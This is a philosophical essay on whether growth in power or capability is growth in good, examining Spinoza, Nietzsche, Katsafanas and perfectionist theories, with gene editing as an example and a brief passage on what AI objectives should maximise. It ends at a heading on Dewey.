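# Is the growth of power the growth of good? Arguments that value lies in expanding capabilities, and the reply that power is only a means

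## What is meant by power, by good, and by a link between them

Philosophers have long asked whether a gain in power is a gain in good. Some, including Spinoza and Nietzsche, have tied the good to the growth of a being's powers. Others, from Plato to Kant, have treated power as a means whose value depends entirely on how it is used, so that a world could become more capable without becoming better. A more modest argument for power is that new abilities let people reach goods they could not have reached, or even imagined, before. The question is now a practical one for people who build artificial intelligence, because they have to decide what it should try to increase.

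Gene editing, which changes chosen stretches of DNA in living cells, is a useful example because the same ability leads to a cure, quite possibly to a weapon, and perhaps to an experience no human has ever had.

The cure is the best documented of these. Babies with neonatal-onset CPS1 deficiency lack a working enzyme for clearing ammonia from the body, and *In Vivo Base Editing for Neonatal Inborn Errors of Metabolism* puts their mortality in early infancy at about 50%, even with prompt and intensive care. According to the review *CRISPR Technology*, researchers designed and made a gene editor for one such baby's own mutation within six months of the birth. The child received two doses, at about seven and eight months of age, and then tolerated more protein, needed less medication and got through viral infections without a dangerous build-up of ammonia. That is a large improvement in one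 patient, but not enough to call the treatment a proven cure. Other editing treatments are further along. The US regulator has now approved an edited-cell therapy for children as young as two with sickle cell disease or a severe inherited anaemia, according to Mondaq's *FDA Expands Indication For Vertex's CASGEVY To Children* (2026).

The weapon is hypothetical but plausible, because know-how that helps one laboratory correct a patient's gene could help another make a germ more dangerous.

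The new experience is the most speculative. Researchers gave the gene for a third pigment to adult monkeys with only two kinds of colour receptor, and *Plasticity in perception* reports that the animals came to tell colours apart as three-receptor animals do. (The therapy added a gene, so it was not gene editing in the strict sense.) No one knows whether anything looked different to the monkeys. *Testing Vision Is Not Testing For Vision* argues that the experiment gave no evidence that it did, since the altered cells may have gone on working as green receptors with a wider range. In *A demonstration of cone function plasticity after gene therapy in achromatopsia*, two of four treated children with complete colour blindness showed strong evidence of new receptor signals in the visual cortex. Any colour they came to see would be new to them but familiar to almost everyone else. An experience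 that no human has had might need something like a fourth receptor, which most birds have, and even that might not be enough. Some women already carry four receptor pigments, but *What we can learn from nature to restore human vision* notes that most of them do not have four-dimensional colour vision, probably because the brain never wires up the extra channel.

Suppose all of this happened. One could say that the baby's recovery counts for gene editing and the weapon counts against it, and that we can't judge gene editing until we have added up the good and bad effects. One could give special weight to the new colours, because nobody had that good before. Or one could say that the ability to do something new was already a gain before anyone used it. These answers rest on different ideas of what power is and what makes a thing good.

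### Power

Power, or capability, is the ability to bring about a range of outcomes. In *A Broad Definition of Agential Power*, the philosopher Pablo Gilabert says more exactly that an agent has power over an outcome to the extent that the agent can voluntarily determine whether it occurs. Agents can act on things, other people or themselves, so repairing a gene, commanding an army and giving up smoking are all uses of power. The definition includes both rational persuasion and brute force. If it included only benign kinds of power, the wording alone would settle whether power is good.

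Power in this sense comes in degrees, and an agent may have more of it for one outcome and less for another, which makes it hard to treat the growth of power as growth in a single quantity. A hospital that gains a gene therapy and loses its emergency ward can do more in one respect and less in another, and the definition gives no way to add the two. Growth is beyond dispute only where an agent keeps every ability it had and gains a further one. In all other cases, someone has to decide how much weight each ability gets. If the weights reflect how good the outcomes are, then measuring power already requires a judgement about the good, which power was supposed to explain.

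Social theorists often use "power" in a narrower sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Power* (2005) traces one tradition through Max Weber, for whom power is the likelihood that an actor can carry out his will despite resistance, and Robert Dahl, for whom A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do what B otherwise would not. Some theorists, including Amy Allen and Steven Lukes in his later work, count this "power over" others as one kind of ability, the ability to impose one's will on people. Hanna Pitkin and Thomas Wartenberg think that "power to" and "power over" are different meanings that no single account should merge. Allen and Lukes's view is more useful for a dispute about value, because it lets us ask whether having this ability is good, as we can with any other ability.

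Power over other people still needs its own name, because when one person gains power over another, the other usually has less control, whereas the ability to treat a disease can grow for everybody at once. Power over others need not be harmful, though. *Elicitory Structural Power and Agential Power* points out that people may welcome or benefit from the power that others have over them, as the baby benefited from the power of the doctors who treated it.

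An ability is also different from its exercise. Lukes calls power "a potentiality that may never be actualized" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). A state that could make a biological weapon but never does still has the power to make one. When people praise power, much of what they admire is its exercise, such as healing the sick rather than being able to heal them. Perfectionism, the view that a good life consists in developing and exercising the capacities central to one's nature, explicitly includes exercise. The view that value lies in merely having an ability is different and much harder to defend.

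Wealth is often used as a stand-in for power because it is easier to count. Gilabert lists economic resources among the things that enable an agent to exercise power, along with status, knowledge, organisation and tools of violence. How much power a resource gives depends on the circumstances. In the year 2000 the richest family in the world could not have bought the baby's treatment, because nobody knew how to make it. The political theorist Peter Morriss calls reducing power to the resources behind it the "vehicle fallacy". Keith Dowding, who argues that Amartya Sen's "capabilities" (what a person is able to do and be) amount to individual power, replies that the reduction need not be a fallacy, depending on how one measures the resources. Even so, a rise in national income is only evidence of a rise in power.

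Intelligence, roughly the skill of working out how to reach a goal, is also different from power. A brilliant prisoner may be able to change far less than a dull heir. Intelligence usually adds to power, given enough time and some means of acting, but an argument that intelligence is good does not by itself show that power is good.

### Good

It is good that the baby received the editor because it prevents a build-up of ammonia. Preventing the build-up is good because the child lives and does not suffer brain damage. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) explains that a chain of reasons like this must eventually reach something whose goodness does not derive from anything further. That thing has final value, which means it is valuable for its own sake. The editor has instrumental value, which means it is valuable because of what it helps to bring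 about. One object can have both kinds of value.

Many writers say "intrinsic" where "final", meaning valuable as an end, would be more accurate. Christine Korsgaard's *Two distinctions in goodness* (1996) separates two contrasts that people treat as one. The first is between ends and means. The second is between things that "have their value in themselves", in the wording Langton (2007) quotes, and things that get it from some other source. *A Distinction in Value* (Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen 1999) says that intrinsic value, as traditionally understood, depends only on a thing's internal properties. It also reports that a line of critics, including Korsgaard, hold that some final values are not intrinsic.

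What an agent can do depends on its surroundings as well as on itself. If someone locks the door, the person inside loses an ability without changing internally. So if only internal properties could give a thing final value, much of what people call power could not have it. We should keep Korsgaard's contrasts apart, which leaves open whether such power has final value.

Something with purely instrumental value adds nothing of its own to the goodness of the world. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that if A is good only because it leads to Z, then Z supplies all the value, and a shorter route to Z would leave the total unchanged. Philosophers disagree about how to value a means with mixed effects. Some would call gene editing instrumentally good because it leads to a cure and instrumentally bad because it leads to a weapon. Others would call it good only if its consequences are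 good taken together, and still others would also count whatever it prevents. An opportunity that nobody takes may also have instrumental value. Lending an artist a house for a year may be good because of what the artist could have made there, even if the artist makes nothing. So someone who thinks power has no final value can still think that some unused abilities have value.

### Three claims and how they fit together

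Most of the positions in the dispute draw on one or more of these claims:

- The identity claim is that growth of power is what goodness consists in.
- The discovery claim is that new powers give access to goods that were unreachable, unknown or non-existent before.
- The neutrality claim is that power has no value of its own and is good or bad according to its use.

The identity and neutrality claims contradict each other, but both could be false, so refuting the identity claim does not establish the neutrality claim. William Frankena's list of things good for their own sake includes "power and experiences of achievement", alongside knowledge, friendship, beauty, justice and much else. Someone who accepts the list rejects both claims, because they think that power is worth something in itself and also that a gain in power can make matters worse if it destroys enough friendship or justice.

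Political philosophers have had a similar argument about freedom. Ian Carter holds that freedom has value independently of the value of the actions one is free to perform. *The importance of liberty is not in its value* replies that people need freedom to do valuable things, but that freedom adds no value of its own. If we replace "freedom" with "power", the reply is very nearly the neutrality claim, and Carter's thesis becomes the middle position, that power has some value of its own but is not the whole of the good.

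The discovery claim can be true while the identity claim is false. Suppose a therapy one day lets people see a fourth dimension of colour, and the experience is wonderful. The new power has given them access to a good nobody knew, but the good lies in the seeing. Someone who gained the ability and never opened their eyes would have the power without what made it worth having. The neutrality claim is compatible with the therapy having great instrumental value, so someone who holds it can still be as enthusiastic about new technology as anyone else. The identity claim has the odd result that discovery is almost trivial, because every new power is already a new good, and whatever it lets people find adds only more power.

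If the identity claim is about what the word "good" means, it faces an argument that G. E. Moore published in 1903, that whatever descriptive property one names, it still makes sense to ask whether having that property is good. Philosophers still disagree about whether the argument works. A defender can avoid it by making a claim about goodness itself rather than the word, saying that goodness consists in the growth of power as heat consists in the motion of molecules. To be supported, that version has to have believable implications for particular cases.

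Harmful powers are the hardest of those cases. If the growth of power is the good, gaining the ability to start an epidemic looks like an improvement. A defender can answer that a weapon destroys more power than it adds, since the dead can do nothing, but this only covers weapons that are used. For a weapon that is never used, the defender must either accept that the world is better for having it or restrict which powers count. Any such restriction needs a reason that does not implicitly rely on some other good.

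The discovery claim has a different weakness. Even if new powers open up new goods, they may bring new evils just as fast. A creature with an extra sense, for example, may be able to suffer in an extra way. To conclude that more power is better on balance, one needs the further premise that the new goods outweigh the new evils, and whether they do is partly a matter of fact.

The two sides also disagree about whether gaining power improves people's aims. If people who can do more tend to want better things, they will mostly use their power well, and the claim that power is neutral could be true but give little reason to worry about its growth. If ability and aims vary independently, as the orthogonality thesis holds that intelligence and final goals do, then aims matter more as power grows.

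The final question is whose power counts. Gilabert observes that a worker may be extremely weak when bargaining alone and much stronger as a member of a union, so even a simple measure of power depends on which agent is chosen. A biological weapon increases the power of the state that owns it and reduces its neighbours' control over their own future. Someone who fully accepts that power and good are identical must still say whether the good is one's own power, the sum of everyone's, or the power of whatever being could become the most powerful.

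People can usually leave such questions half answered. A hospital can pay for gene therapy without a theory of final value, and change course if the results are bad. An AI system's objective, the quantity that its training or planning pushes upward, leaves much less room for error. A strong optimiser keeps increasing its measure even where that measure differs from the good, and the stronger it is, the further it can go in those cases. If the measure is the range of outcomes the system can bring about, the ability to cause an epidemic may count for as much as the ability to stop one. Some writers want advanced AI to expand power or intelligence for its own sake. A sound measure of power would be the right thing to maximise if the identity claim is true, but if the claim is false, a system that maximised power perfectly could make the world worse.

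## The view that growth of power is itself the good

The main arguments that the growth of power is itself the good are much older than AI. In the seventeenth century, Baruch Spinoza tried to derive this claim from what it is to be a thing. Friedrich Nietzsche stated it in 1888 with very little argument, and the contemporary philosopher Paul Katsafanas has tried to supply the missing argument.

### Spinoza on virtue and power

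Spinoza wrote the *Ethics* like a geometry textbook, with definitions, axioms and numbered propositions with proofs. The steps relevant here are in Parts 3 and 4, cited from R. H. M. Elwes's translation, which Project Gutenberg put online in 1997.

1. Only an outside cause can destroy a thing (Part 3, proposition 4). Spinoza treats this as self-evident, because the definition of a thing states what it is and can't also contain what would abolish it.
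2. Each thing therefore strives, so far as it can, to persist in its own being (proposition 6).
3. This striving is the thing's "actual essence" (proposition 7). A horse does not first exist and then, as a further fact, try to go on existing. The effort is what the horse is, and Spinoza uses "power" and "endeavour" for the same thing.
4. Joy is the passage to a greater perfection, and sadness is the passage to a lesser one (note to proposition 11, where Elwes has "pleasure" and "pain"). A thing becomes more perfect when its power of action increases.
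5. People call a thing good when it helps to preserve them, which Spinoza equates with increasing their power to act (Part 4, proposition 8).
6. Virtue and power are the same thing (definition 8).

This is very close to the identity claim, but it concerns what is good for a particular being. Spinoza thinks people judge things good because they strive for them, rather than the reverse. Music is good for someone who is melancholy, bad for someone in mourning, and neither for someone who is deaf. Nature as a whole has infinite power and no purposes, so on Spinoza's view the universe cannot get better by becoming more capable. Only finite things, such as people, can gain power, and the gain is good for them.

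Spinoza's "power" is also narrower than the ability to bring about a range of outcomes. In his sense, a person acts only when the effect follows from the person's own nature and can be understood from that nature alone. A man who takes over a company because he can't control his envy can do more than before, but Spinoza would call him largely passive, since the envy depends on things outside him. A thing must also remain what it is as its power grows. Turning a horse into a man would destroy the horse as completely as turning it into an insect. This restriction brings Spinoza close to perfectionism. It is easy to lose when people borrow his vocabulary, as the writer Daniel Faggella does in using the Latin word *potentia* for what he thinks AI should expand.

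Spinoza's argument is weakest at the beginning, where he tries to prove that things naturally try to preserve themselves. The idea was already centuries old, as the reference article *Striving* points out. Suppose nothing inside a stone can destroy it. Then the stone will last if nothing outside destroys it, but it doesn't follow that the stone makes an effort to last. *Spinoza's Conatus Doctrine* quotes the scholar Don Garrett's remark that the argument appears to be "one of the most egregiously equivocal in all of early modern philosophy". There are also apparent counterexamples, such as people who kill themselves and time bombs, which contain what will blow them up. Spinoza answers that outside causes have overcome the person who dies by suicide, but if every case of self-destruction gets that explanation, it is hard to see what would count as evidence against him.

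Even a proof that everything strives to persist would not show that everything strives to grow. Spinoza treats preservation and increase as obviously the same, linking them only with the words "that is". The best reason to connect them is his axiom that for any individual thing there is something stronger that can destroy it. Anything trying to survive could therefore use more power. But that makes power a means to survival, which is consistent with the neutrality claim. To get the identity claim, Spinoza has to say that existing is exercising power, so that more power means existing more fully rather than for longer. He says this and adds that nothing is more perfect merely because it has lasted longer. Readers who don't share his view that things can be more or less real have little reason to accept this account of existence.

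### Why Spinoza thinks powerful people cooperate

Spinoza equates virtue with power, but he thought this view led to friendship and civil society rather than conquest, for reasons he gives in propositions 35 to 37 of Part 4 of the *Ethics*. People agree in nature to the extent that they live by reason, and whatever agrees with our nature is good for us, so nothing is more useful to a person than other reasonable people (35). The highest good of such people is understanding, which Spinoza calls knowledge of God. Everyone can have it at once, because one person's understanding of a proof does not reduce anyone else's (36). So whoever pursues this good will want it for others as well (37).

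The argument from usefulness is quite strong for human beings. A person alone has to grow food, keep watch and treat their own illnesses, while two people who combine their efforts can do things that neither could do alone. But the argument is only as strong as the need for others. A being that made everything it required, repaired itself and learned nothing from its neighbours would have no use for their reasonableness. Spinoza could reply that no finite being is this self-sufficient, since there is always something stronger. That would give the being a reason to seek allies who could help against the stronger thing, but not to care about creatures too weak to make a difference.

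Because understanding can be shared, nobody has to take it from anyone else. This removes one motive for fighting, but it does not give people a motive to help each other. Two mathematicians on different planets could pursue the same proofs while being completely indifferent to each other. And pursuing understanding still takes land, energy and time, which people cannot all use at once.

Spinoza also has a psychological argument. When we imagine something like ourselves feeling an emotion, we come to feel it too (Part 3, proposition 27), so we try to relieve the suffering of whatever we pity. This could hold between beings who do not need each other, but only if they are alike. Spinoza accepts this limit in a note to proposition 37 of Part 4, where he grants that animals feel but says people may use them as they please because their nature differs from ours. A being that differed from us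 as much as we differ from cattle could reason about us in the same way. So Spinoza's argument supports cooperation among beings who are similar, reasonable and of some use to one another, but the growth of power does not guarantee that they will stay that way.

### Nietzsche and the overcoming of resistance

In section 2 of *The Antichrist*, Nietzsche defines the good as whatever heightens the feeling of power, the will to power, and power itself in human beings, and the bad as whatever comes from weakness. He describes happiness as the feeling that power is growing and resistance is being overcome. He rejects contentment, peace and pity, and says that the weak should perish.

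Nietzsche runs together the feeling of power and power itself, which anyone who equates the growth of power with the growth of good has to separate. A drug might make someone feel powerful while leaving them unable to stand. According to *Nietzsche on the value of power and pleasure* (2022), Nietzsche claims in this passage that whatever heightens the feeling is good, not that the feeling itself is good. This claim is a problem for Katsafanas, who thinks Nietzsche objects to conventional morality because it makes people feel stronger while making them weaker, since it implies that a morality with this effect is good.

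Bernard Reginster's *The Affirmation of Life* (2006) offers a more precise account of power, in which the will to power is a will to overcome resistance in the pursuit of some end. A climber wants to reach the top, but she also wants the climb to be hard, and would feel cheated to learn that she could have taken a lift. On this reading, nobody can will power alone, because resistance has to obstruct some other aim. The climber also cannot stay satisfied for long, because a summit she has already reached offers no resistance, so she has to find another mountain to climb.

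Domination is only one way of overcoming resistance. A composer struggling with a quartet is exercising power in this sense without ruling anybody, and a dictator whose subjects obey instantly may be exercising very little. Having resources is also different from exercising power, since an heir who can buy his way past every obstacle may never overcome anything.

Power in Reginster's sense, the overcoming of resistance, can shrink while ability grows. If a climber buys a helicopter, she can reach more summits, but she will overcome less in reaching most of them. So someone who thinks the good consists in overcoming resistance cannot welcome every new capability. They would have to ask whether it opens up harder and more interesting projects or just makes the old ones trivial. Gene therapy removes a resistance from the lives of sick children and their parents, and it would be strange to regret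 that. One could reply that healthy children go on to face better challenges, but the amount of resistance does not seem to determine which challenges are better.

John Richardson understands the will to power differently, as the tendency of each drive to redirect other drives towards its own ends, which is closer to domination. Brian Leiter, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nietzsche's Moral and Political Philosophy*, thinks Richardson's version explains human behaviour somewhat better, though he doubts that either version could explain all of it.

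### Katsafanas's argument from the nature of action

In *Agency and the Foundations of Ethics* (2013), Katsafanas builds on Reginster's idea of power. He is a constitutivist, meaning that he tries to derive claims about what people should do from what it is to act at all. *Rescuing Nietzsche from Constitutivism* (Robertson 2017) carefully reconstructs Katsafanas's argument before attacking it.

Chess shows how the argument is supposed to work. Checkmate is the constitutive aim of chess, meaning that someone who moves the pieces without trying to checkmate the opponent isn't playing chess. This aim also sets a standard of success, which gives players reason to make moves that lead to checkmate. People can escape that standard by not playing, but they can't avoid acting, so if action itself had a constitutive aim, everyone would be subject to its standard, whatever else they wanted.

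Katsafanas argues that overcoming resistance is such an aim. He thinks that all human action comes from drives, and that a drive is for an activity rather than a particular result. A painter with a creative drive finishes one picture and starts another, because the drive is for painting itself. Such an activity needs obstacles to work against, so he concludes that all action aims at encountering and overcoming resistance. In his view, people want only the kind of resistance that suits what they are doing, since otherwise they would injure themselves to make everyday tasks harder.

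Katsafanas gives action a second constitutive aim, which he calls agential activity. Anyone who acts aims to approve of what they are doing in a way that would survive learning more about their own motives. If the will to power is among the motives of every action, nobody can approve of anything they do in this way without approving of the will to power. Katsafanas concludes that people should give up any value that conflicts with it. The values he thinks suspect include compassion, equality and the absence of suffering, at least in the forms that Nietzsche attacked.

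Power is not the only value in his theory. People also get values from their culture and temperament, and these give them reasons too, but power is the standard for judging those values. This is weaker than the claim that power and the good are identical, but it is the most developed attempt to show that power is a standard for everyone.

#### Does all action aim at overcoming resistance?

Someone lying on a couch watching a bad sitcom does not seem to be seeking a struggle. Katsafanas replies that even this viewer meets some resistance, having to pay attention, stay propped up and ignore competing desires. Silk (2013), reviewing *Agency and the Foundations of Ethics*, changes the example so that the viewer is lying flat, with the screen at a perfect angle, and is happy to drift off. Even if some resistance remains, it is odd to say that the viewer is aiming at it. *Nietzsche on the value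 of power and pleasure* makes a similar objection to Katsafanas's suggestion that acting means changing the world, which requires overcoming resistance. I have to push against the air to cross a room, but that is not my aim in crossing it.

Katsafanas also replies that a small action often belongs to a larger one. Moving a pen meets little resistance, but it may be part of writing a difficult paper. Silk answers that this makes the claim too easy to satisfy, because everyone takes on some challenges in life and every action is part of a life. Every action would then count as aiming at power, no matter what it was like.

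People seek out difficulty, such as crosswords and marathons, more than a simple theory of pleasure would predict. Hedonists noticed this too. The nineteenth-century utilitarian Henry Sidgwick wrote that the pleasures of pursuit often matter more than those of attainment, and that a player may want the excitement of the contest. The examples show that many people enjoy overcoming resistance, but they give much less support to the claim that everyone aims at it in everything they do.

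#### Is an aim good because nobody can escape it?

Even if the psychology is right, it could be a misfortune that we are built this way. If a creature could not help seeking revenge, that would not show that revenge is good. Nietzsche himself, in *Beyond Good and Evil*, asks why anyone should make a principle out of what they already are and must be.

Katsafanas agrees that inescapability creates no reasons. In his view, any aim gives the person who has it some reason to pursue it, and inescapability only means that this aim is always present. He thinks most people already accept that if you aim at something, you have reason to take steps towards it.

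Robertson thinks this argument has a gap because "success" can mean two things. It can mean achieving one's aim, as a burglar does when he gets the safe open, or it can mean doing well in a way that counts in favour of what one did. That action has an aim supports the first meaning, but Katsafanas needs the second. And if someone has no reason to take up an activity, it is peculiar to think that starting it creates a reason to do it thoroughly.

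This seems right, but many philosophers think that a person's aims give them reasons, so Katsafanas is not alone in needing the premise. However, the premise creates a problem for the identity claim. If every aim gives reasons, the aim of relieving pain does so just as directly as the aim of overcoming resistance, and a further argument is needed for favoring power over other aims.

#### Why care about succeeding as an agent?

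Someone might accept that action aims at power but be content not to perform "actions" in this sense. They could "schmact" instead, which is just like acting but lacks the aim. Similarly, a chess player who moves a knight diagonally need not care when her opponent tells her that she isn't playing chess. David Enoch and other critics of constitutivism have pressed this worry in various forms.

Katsafanas replies that nobody can choose to schmact, because choosing and trying are themselves actions and so already have the aim. Even the protester on the couch is acting intentionally. Robertson finds this inconclusive, since people often follow their values with little reflection and no deliberate choice, but he does not claim to have refuted it.

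In any case, Katsafanas's reply makes action inescapable only by setting the standard so low that watching television meets it. Everybody then meets the standard all the time, and an agent who cannot avoid overcoming a little resistance can reasonably ask why they should try to overcome a lot.

Katsafanas answers that anyone who approves of an aim is committed to fulfilling it as far as possible. Silk points out that a person can approve of making money without approving of making as much as possible. He also doubts that approving of an action means approving of everything that caused it. Someone might be glad to have written a book and still wish that resentment had not been their motive.

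Katsafanas's other answer is that reasons of power are always present. On his view, someone choosing between a life of philosophy and a life of loafing has a reason of power at every moment to favour philosophy, because it is the harder activity. The desire to loaf comes and goes, while the reasons of power add up over the years. He does not claim that the reason to philosophise is stronger in any given hour, and he allows that a tired person may have most reason to rest.

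Robertson counts the reasons differently. Loafing also overcomes some resistance, so there is a reason of power for loafing too. And if philosophy gets in the way of loafing, which the loafer values, there are also reasons against philosophy. Once all the reasons on both sides are counted, the totals are equal. The method also gives every reason the same weight, so helping someone in desperate need counts for no more than finishing a game of chess, which is very hard to believe.

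Katsafanas also has trouble saying when a value conflicts with power. By his definition, a value conflicts with power if it supports doing something that the will to power gives us a reason not to do. Silk imagines that the will to power gives someone a reason to put a hand in a fire, because the fire would offer resistance. Self-preservation counts against doing this, so it conflicts with power and must be rejected. Katsafanas does not want this result, and Silk suggests that he count only conflicts that arise often enough. That might work, but someone would have to decide how often a conflict must arise to count.

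The argument therefore faces a dilemma. All action may aim at overcoming resistance if almost anything counts as doing so, but then the standard hardly guides anyone. Once the standard is demanding enough to rank philosophy above television, it is no longer plausible that everyone is already committed to it.

### Did Nietzsche think power was an objective standard?

Nietzsche wanted to examine the value of moral values. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nietzsche’s Ethics* notes that this involves both the values being examined and the values used to assess them. Richard Schacht and others have argued that Nietzsche's standard of assessment is power, and that he took it to be a fact about the world that power is what has value.

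Leiter thinks this is a mistake. The argument these readers attribute to Nietzsche resembles John Stuart Mill's notorious proof that happiness is desirable because people desire it. Leiter considers a better version, which assumes that nothing can be valuable for a person who cannot want it. If people can want only power, then either power is valuable or nothing is. But Leiter finds it implausible that people want only power, and he thinks Nietzsche did not believe it. In *The Antichrist* itself, Nietzsche complains that the will to power is missing from humanity's highest values, and it could not be missing from them if it were present in everything people do.

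There is also less textual evidence than the fame of the phrase "will to power" suggests. Nietzsche hardly mentions the idea in *Ecce Homo*, where he reviews his whole career, or in the prefaces he added to earlier books in 1886. The best-known passage declares that the world is will to power and nothing besides. Nietzsche had discarded it by the spring of 1887, but his editors put it into *The Will to Power*. According to Leiter, the remarks that make power an objective measure of value all come from unpublished notebooks. In a published book, Nietzsche wrote that nature is always without value until someone gives it some.

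A defender of Schacht could cite section 2 of *The Antichrist*, which Nietzsche prepared for publication. But Nietzsche could state there what he counts as good and still think that no fact makes the statement true. *Nietzsche on the value of power and pleasure* observes that Katsafanas, in a paper recommending *The Antichrist* as a guide to Nietzsche's positive views, still relies mainly on the notebooks to justify power's special status.

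Nadeem Hussain sees a different mistake. He thinks Nietzsche was tempted to infer, wrongly, what people should value from what is natural or inescapable for living things. (Nick Land, a later admirer of Nietzsche, draws a comparable lesson about intelligence from competition.) In 2007 Hussain argued that Nietzsche's creators of value engage in a kind of make-believe, treating things as valuable in themselves while knowing that nothing is. By 2013 he doubted, as Leiter does, that Nietzsche had any definite theory of what value judgements mean.

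Katsafanas offers a way to reconcile the two sides. He argues that power need not have value independently of us, because the structure of our actions commits us to valuing it. Silk objects that this explains why we must think power valuable, but not how human beings create its value. The solution also requires the will to power to be present in every action, so the passages where Nietzsche says it can be lacking are a problem here too. Katsafanas could reply that those passages are about how much will to power someone has.

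Leiter seems to have the stronger case about the texts. Nietzsche may never have had, or wanted, a proof that power is the good. *Nietzsche on the value of power and pleasure* suggests that he took our admiration for great individuals for granted and then tried to undermine our admiration for everything else, including virtue, knowledge and pleasure. Readers who admire Beethoven and also care about pain will want a reason to stop caring about pain, but according to the article, Nietzsche's arguments against pleasure are unconvincing.

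### The powerful and cruel agent

Robertson imagines Fred, a serial killer who cares about very little except killing. Fred's project is difficult, because he has to plan, hide the evidence and outwit the police for years, and he wholeheartedly approves of what he is doing. Katsafanas's theory seems to imply that Fred has more reason to continue than to do anything else. Silk raises the same problem with JoJo, a character invented by the philosopher Susan Wolf, who grows up as the son of a sadistic dictator and fully shares his father's values.

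One possible argument against murder is that Fred will probably end up in prison, where he will have fewer resistances to overcome. Robertson replies that this argument depends on the quality of the police, and that prison offers plenty of resistance to a determined killer. Katsafanas says that we should not expect a Nietzschean theory to agree with ordinary morality everywhere, and that its results vary with what a person values. The theory rules out murder for most people because they value human life, but Fred and JoJo do not.

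Spinoza would deny that cruel people are as powerful as they look. A cruel person acts from hatred, which is a passion that outside causes produce in him. He will probably also feel some pain along with his pleasure, because he shares the pain of anyone he recognises as similar to himself. There is some truth in this, since cruelty often goes with fear and a lack of self-control. But whether a particular tyrant is weak and conflicted is a factual question, and the answer may be no. The argument also doesn't apply to someone who does terrible things to people because they are in his way, without hating them, and who finds them no more similar to himself than Spinoza found animals.

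The remaining option is to judge by total power, counting the victims' along with the agent's. This gives the expected verdict on Fred, but neither Spinoza's argument nor Katsafanas's leads to it, because both start from what each agent is already striving for. Nietzsche, on Thomas Hurka's reading, would reject it outright, since he cared about the greatest perfection of the few most perfect individuals, whatever happened to the rest. Torture could also increase the total. If a dictator tortures a hundred prisoners and the terror lets him build the best laboratories in the world, human abilities may grow faster than they would have without him. A defender of the identity claim can point out that the prisoners lose power while they are in pain, but the power gained through the laboratories may well outweigh that loss. The defender has to appeal to something other than power to say that the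 torture was bad in a way the laboratories cannot make up for.

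## The view that developing human capacities is the good, and the problem of harmful capacities

Perfectionists can avoid some of these results because they value only the capacities central to human nature. A talent for torture may not be one of them, depending on how a perfectionist decides which capacities count.

### Aristotle, Hurka and Kraut

Aristotle's argument, in the first book of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, starts with craftsmen. A flute player's function is to play the flute, and a good flute player plays it well. Eyes and hands have functions too, so Aristotle asks whether a human being as such has one. He rules out staying alive and growing, which plants also do, and perceiving, which horses and oxen also do. That leaves living by reason. He concludes that the human good is to live by reason, and to do so well, over a whole life.

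Aristotle holds that living well takes virtues such as courage and justice, so he would not count a brilliant swindler as a success. He distinguishes cleverness, which is skill in achieving any aim, from practical wisdom, which also requires a good aim. He also thinks activity matters more than ability, since someone could have every virtue and sleep through life. He compares this to the Olympic Games, where only competitors can win the crown, even if stronger men are watching.

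The argument has well-known gaps. A hand can have a function without the whole person having one. Reason is also not the only thing that sets humans apart from other animals. Bernard Williams pointed out that if we started from other distinctive traits, we could just as easily arrive at a morality of lighting fires, ruining the environment or killing things for fun.

Thomas Hurka's *Perfectionism* (1993) bases the human good on properties that humans have essentially and have as living things, rather than on what is distinctive of humans. Being made of matter doesn't qualify, because stones are made of matter too. The properties that qualify are a working body, rationality in forming beliefs, and rationality in carrying out intentions, and each comes in degrees. Knowing a law of physics counts for more than knowing how many grains of sand are on a beach, because the law explains so much else.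 A plan counts for more if it stretches over years and organises many smaller aims, regardless of whether it is kind or cruel.

Richard Kraut's *What Is Good and Why* (2007) begins with living things in general. A tree does well when it grows to its full size and its roots and leaves work properly. Similarly, people do well when they develop their physical, sensory, emotional, intellectual and social powers and enjoy using them. A pianist who has come to hate the piano is therefore missing part of the good, however well she plays. A torturer is also less likely to flourish on Kraut's account, because cruelty may stunt a person's affections. But cruelty to some people may not always prevent love for others.

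The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2007) calls theories like these "human nature perfectionism". It contrasts them with "objective goods perfectionism", whose supporters identify goods such as friendship and understanding without deriving them from human nature.

None of these theories amounts to the claim that the growth of power is the growth of good. A traveller with a translation app gains the power to order dinner in forty languages, but she develops very little. A prisoner who teaches himself mathematics develops a great deal while remaining almost powerless. If he then never thought about mathematics again, most perfectionists would say that he had lost most of what made learning it worthwhile.

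### Does human nature decide which capacities are good?

A human nature perfectionist holds that reasoning is good because it is central to being human. The philosopher Philip Kitcher criticises this view, and mainly Hurka's version of it, in *Essence and perfection* (1999). He objects that perfectionists rely on prior value judgements to choose which capacities count. People reason, but they also deceive each other and bear grudges. If we leave deceit out of human nature because it is bad, we must have judged it bad on other grounds. But if we choose the capacities without thinking about value, we have no assurance that developing them will be good.

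Hurka chooses among human properties without relying on value, by looking for those that explain the most of what people do. We explain why a woman crossed the road by what she wanted and believed, and we explain almost everything else she does in the same way, whereas a grudge explains only some of it. This is a reasonable test, but a biologist asked to explain human beings might put reproduction at the centre instead. And Hurka's test picks out the capacity to reason about anything, including how to poison someone.

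He could also say that we can legitimately check a theory against our judgements about cases, just as a physicist checks a theory against observations. It would be interesting to find that knowledge, skill and health, which we already thought good, are all developments of capacities essential to us. But this would give someone who doubted that reasoning was good no new reason to believe it, and someone who was unsure about a harmful capacity would have to decide whether developing it was good before fitting the theory to that judgement.

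The perfectionist could also openly make a single value judgement, that developing one's nature is good, and treat what that nature is as a purely descriptive question. It is still unclear why developing one's nature should be good. Every theory of value rests on some claim it can't prove, and a hedonist can't prove that pleasure is good. But pleasure seems good to almost anyone who feels it, whereas the fact that a trait is essential to a species doesn't seem good or bad.

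Philippa Foot would reject the demand for a neutral description. On her view, we have to know how wolves live to know what a wolf is, and a wolf that eats with the pack without joining the hunt is defective. A cruel person may be a defective human in the same way. This answers the torturer example, but it does so by including the judgement against cruelty in the account of what humans are.

Objective goods perfectionists avoid the problem by saying nothing about human nature. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that they need another explanation of why friendship belongs on the list of goods and stamp collecting does not. Kitcher's objection makes it hard to exclude harmful capacities by appealing to human nature, because people who disagree about those capacities will also disagree about what belongs in human nature. It does not show that either kind of perfectionist has chosen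 the wrong goods.

### Dewey on growth and the burglar

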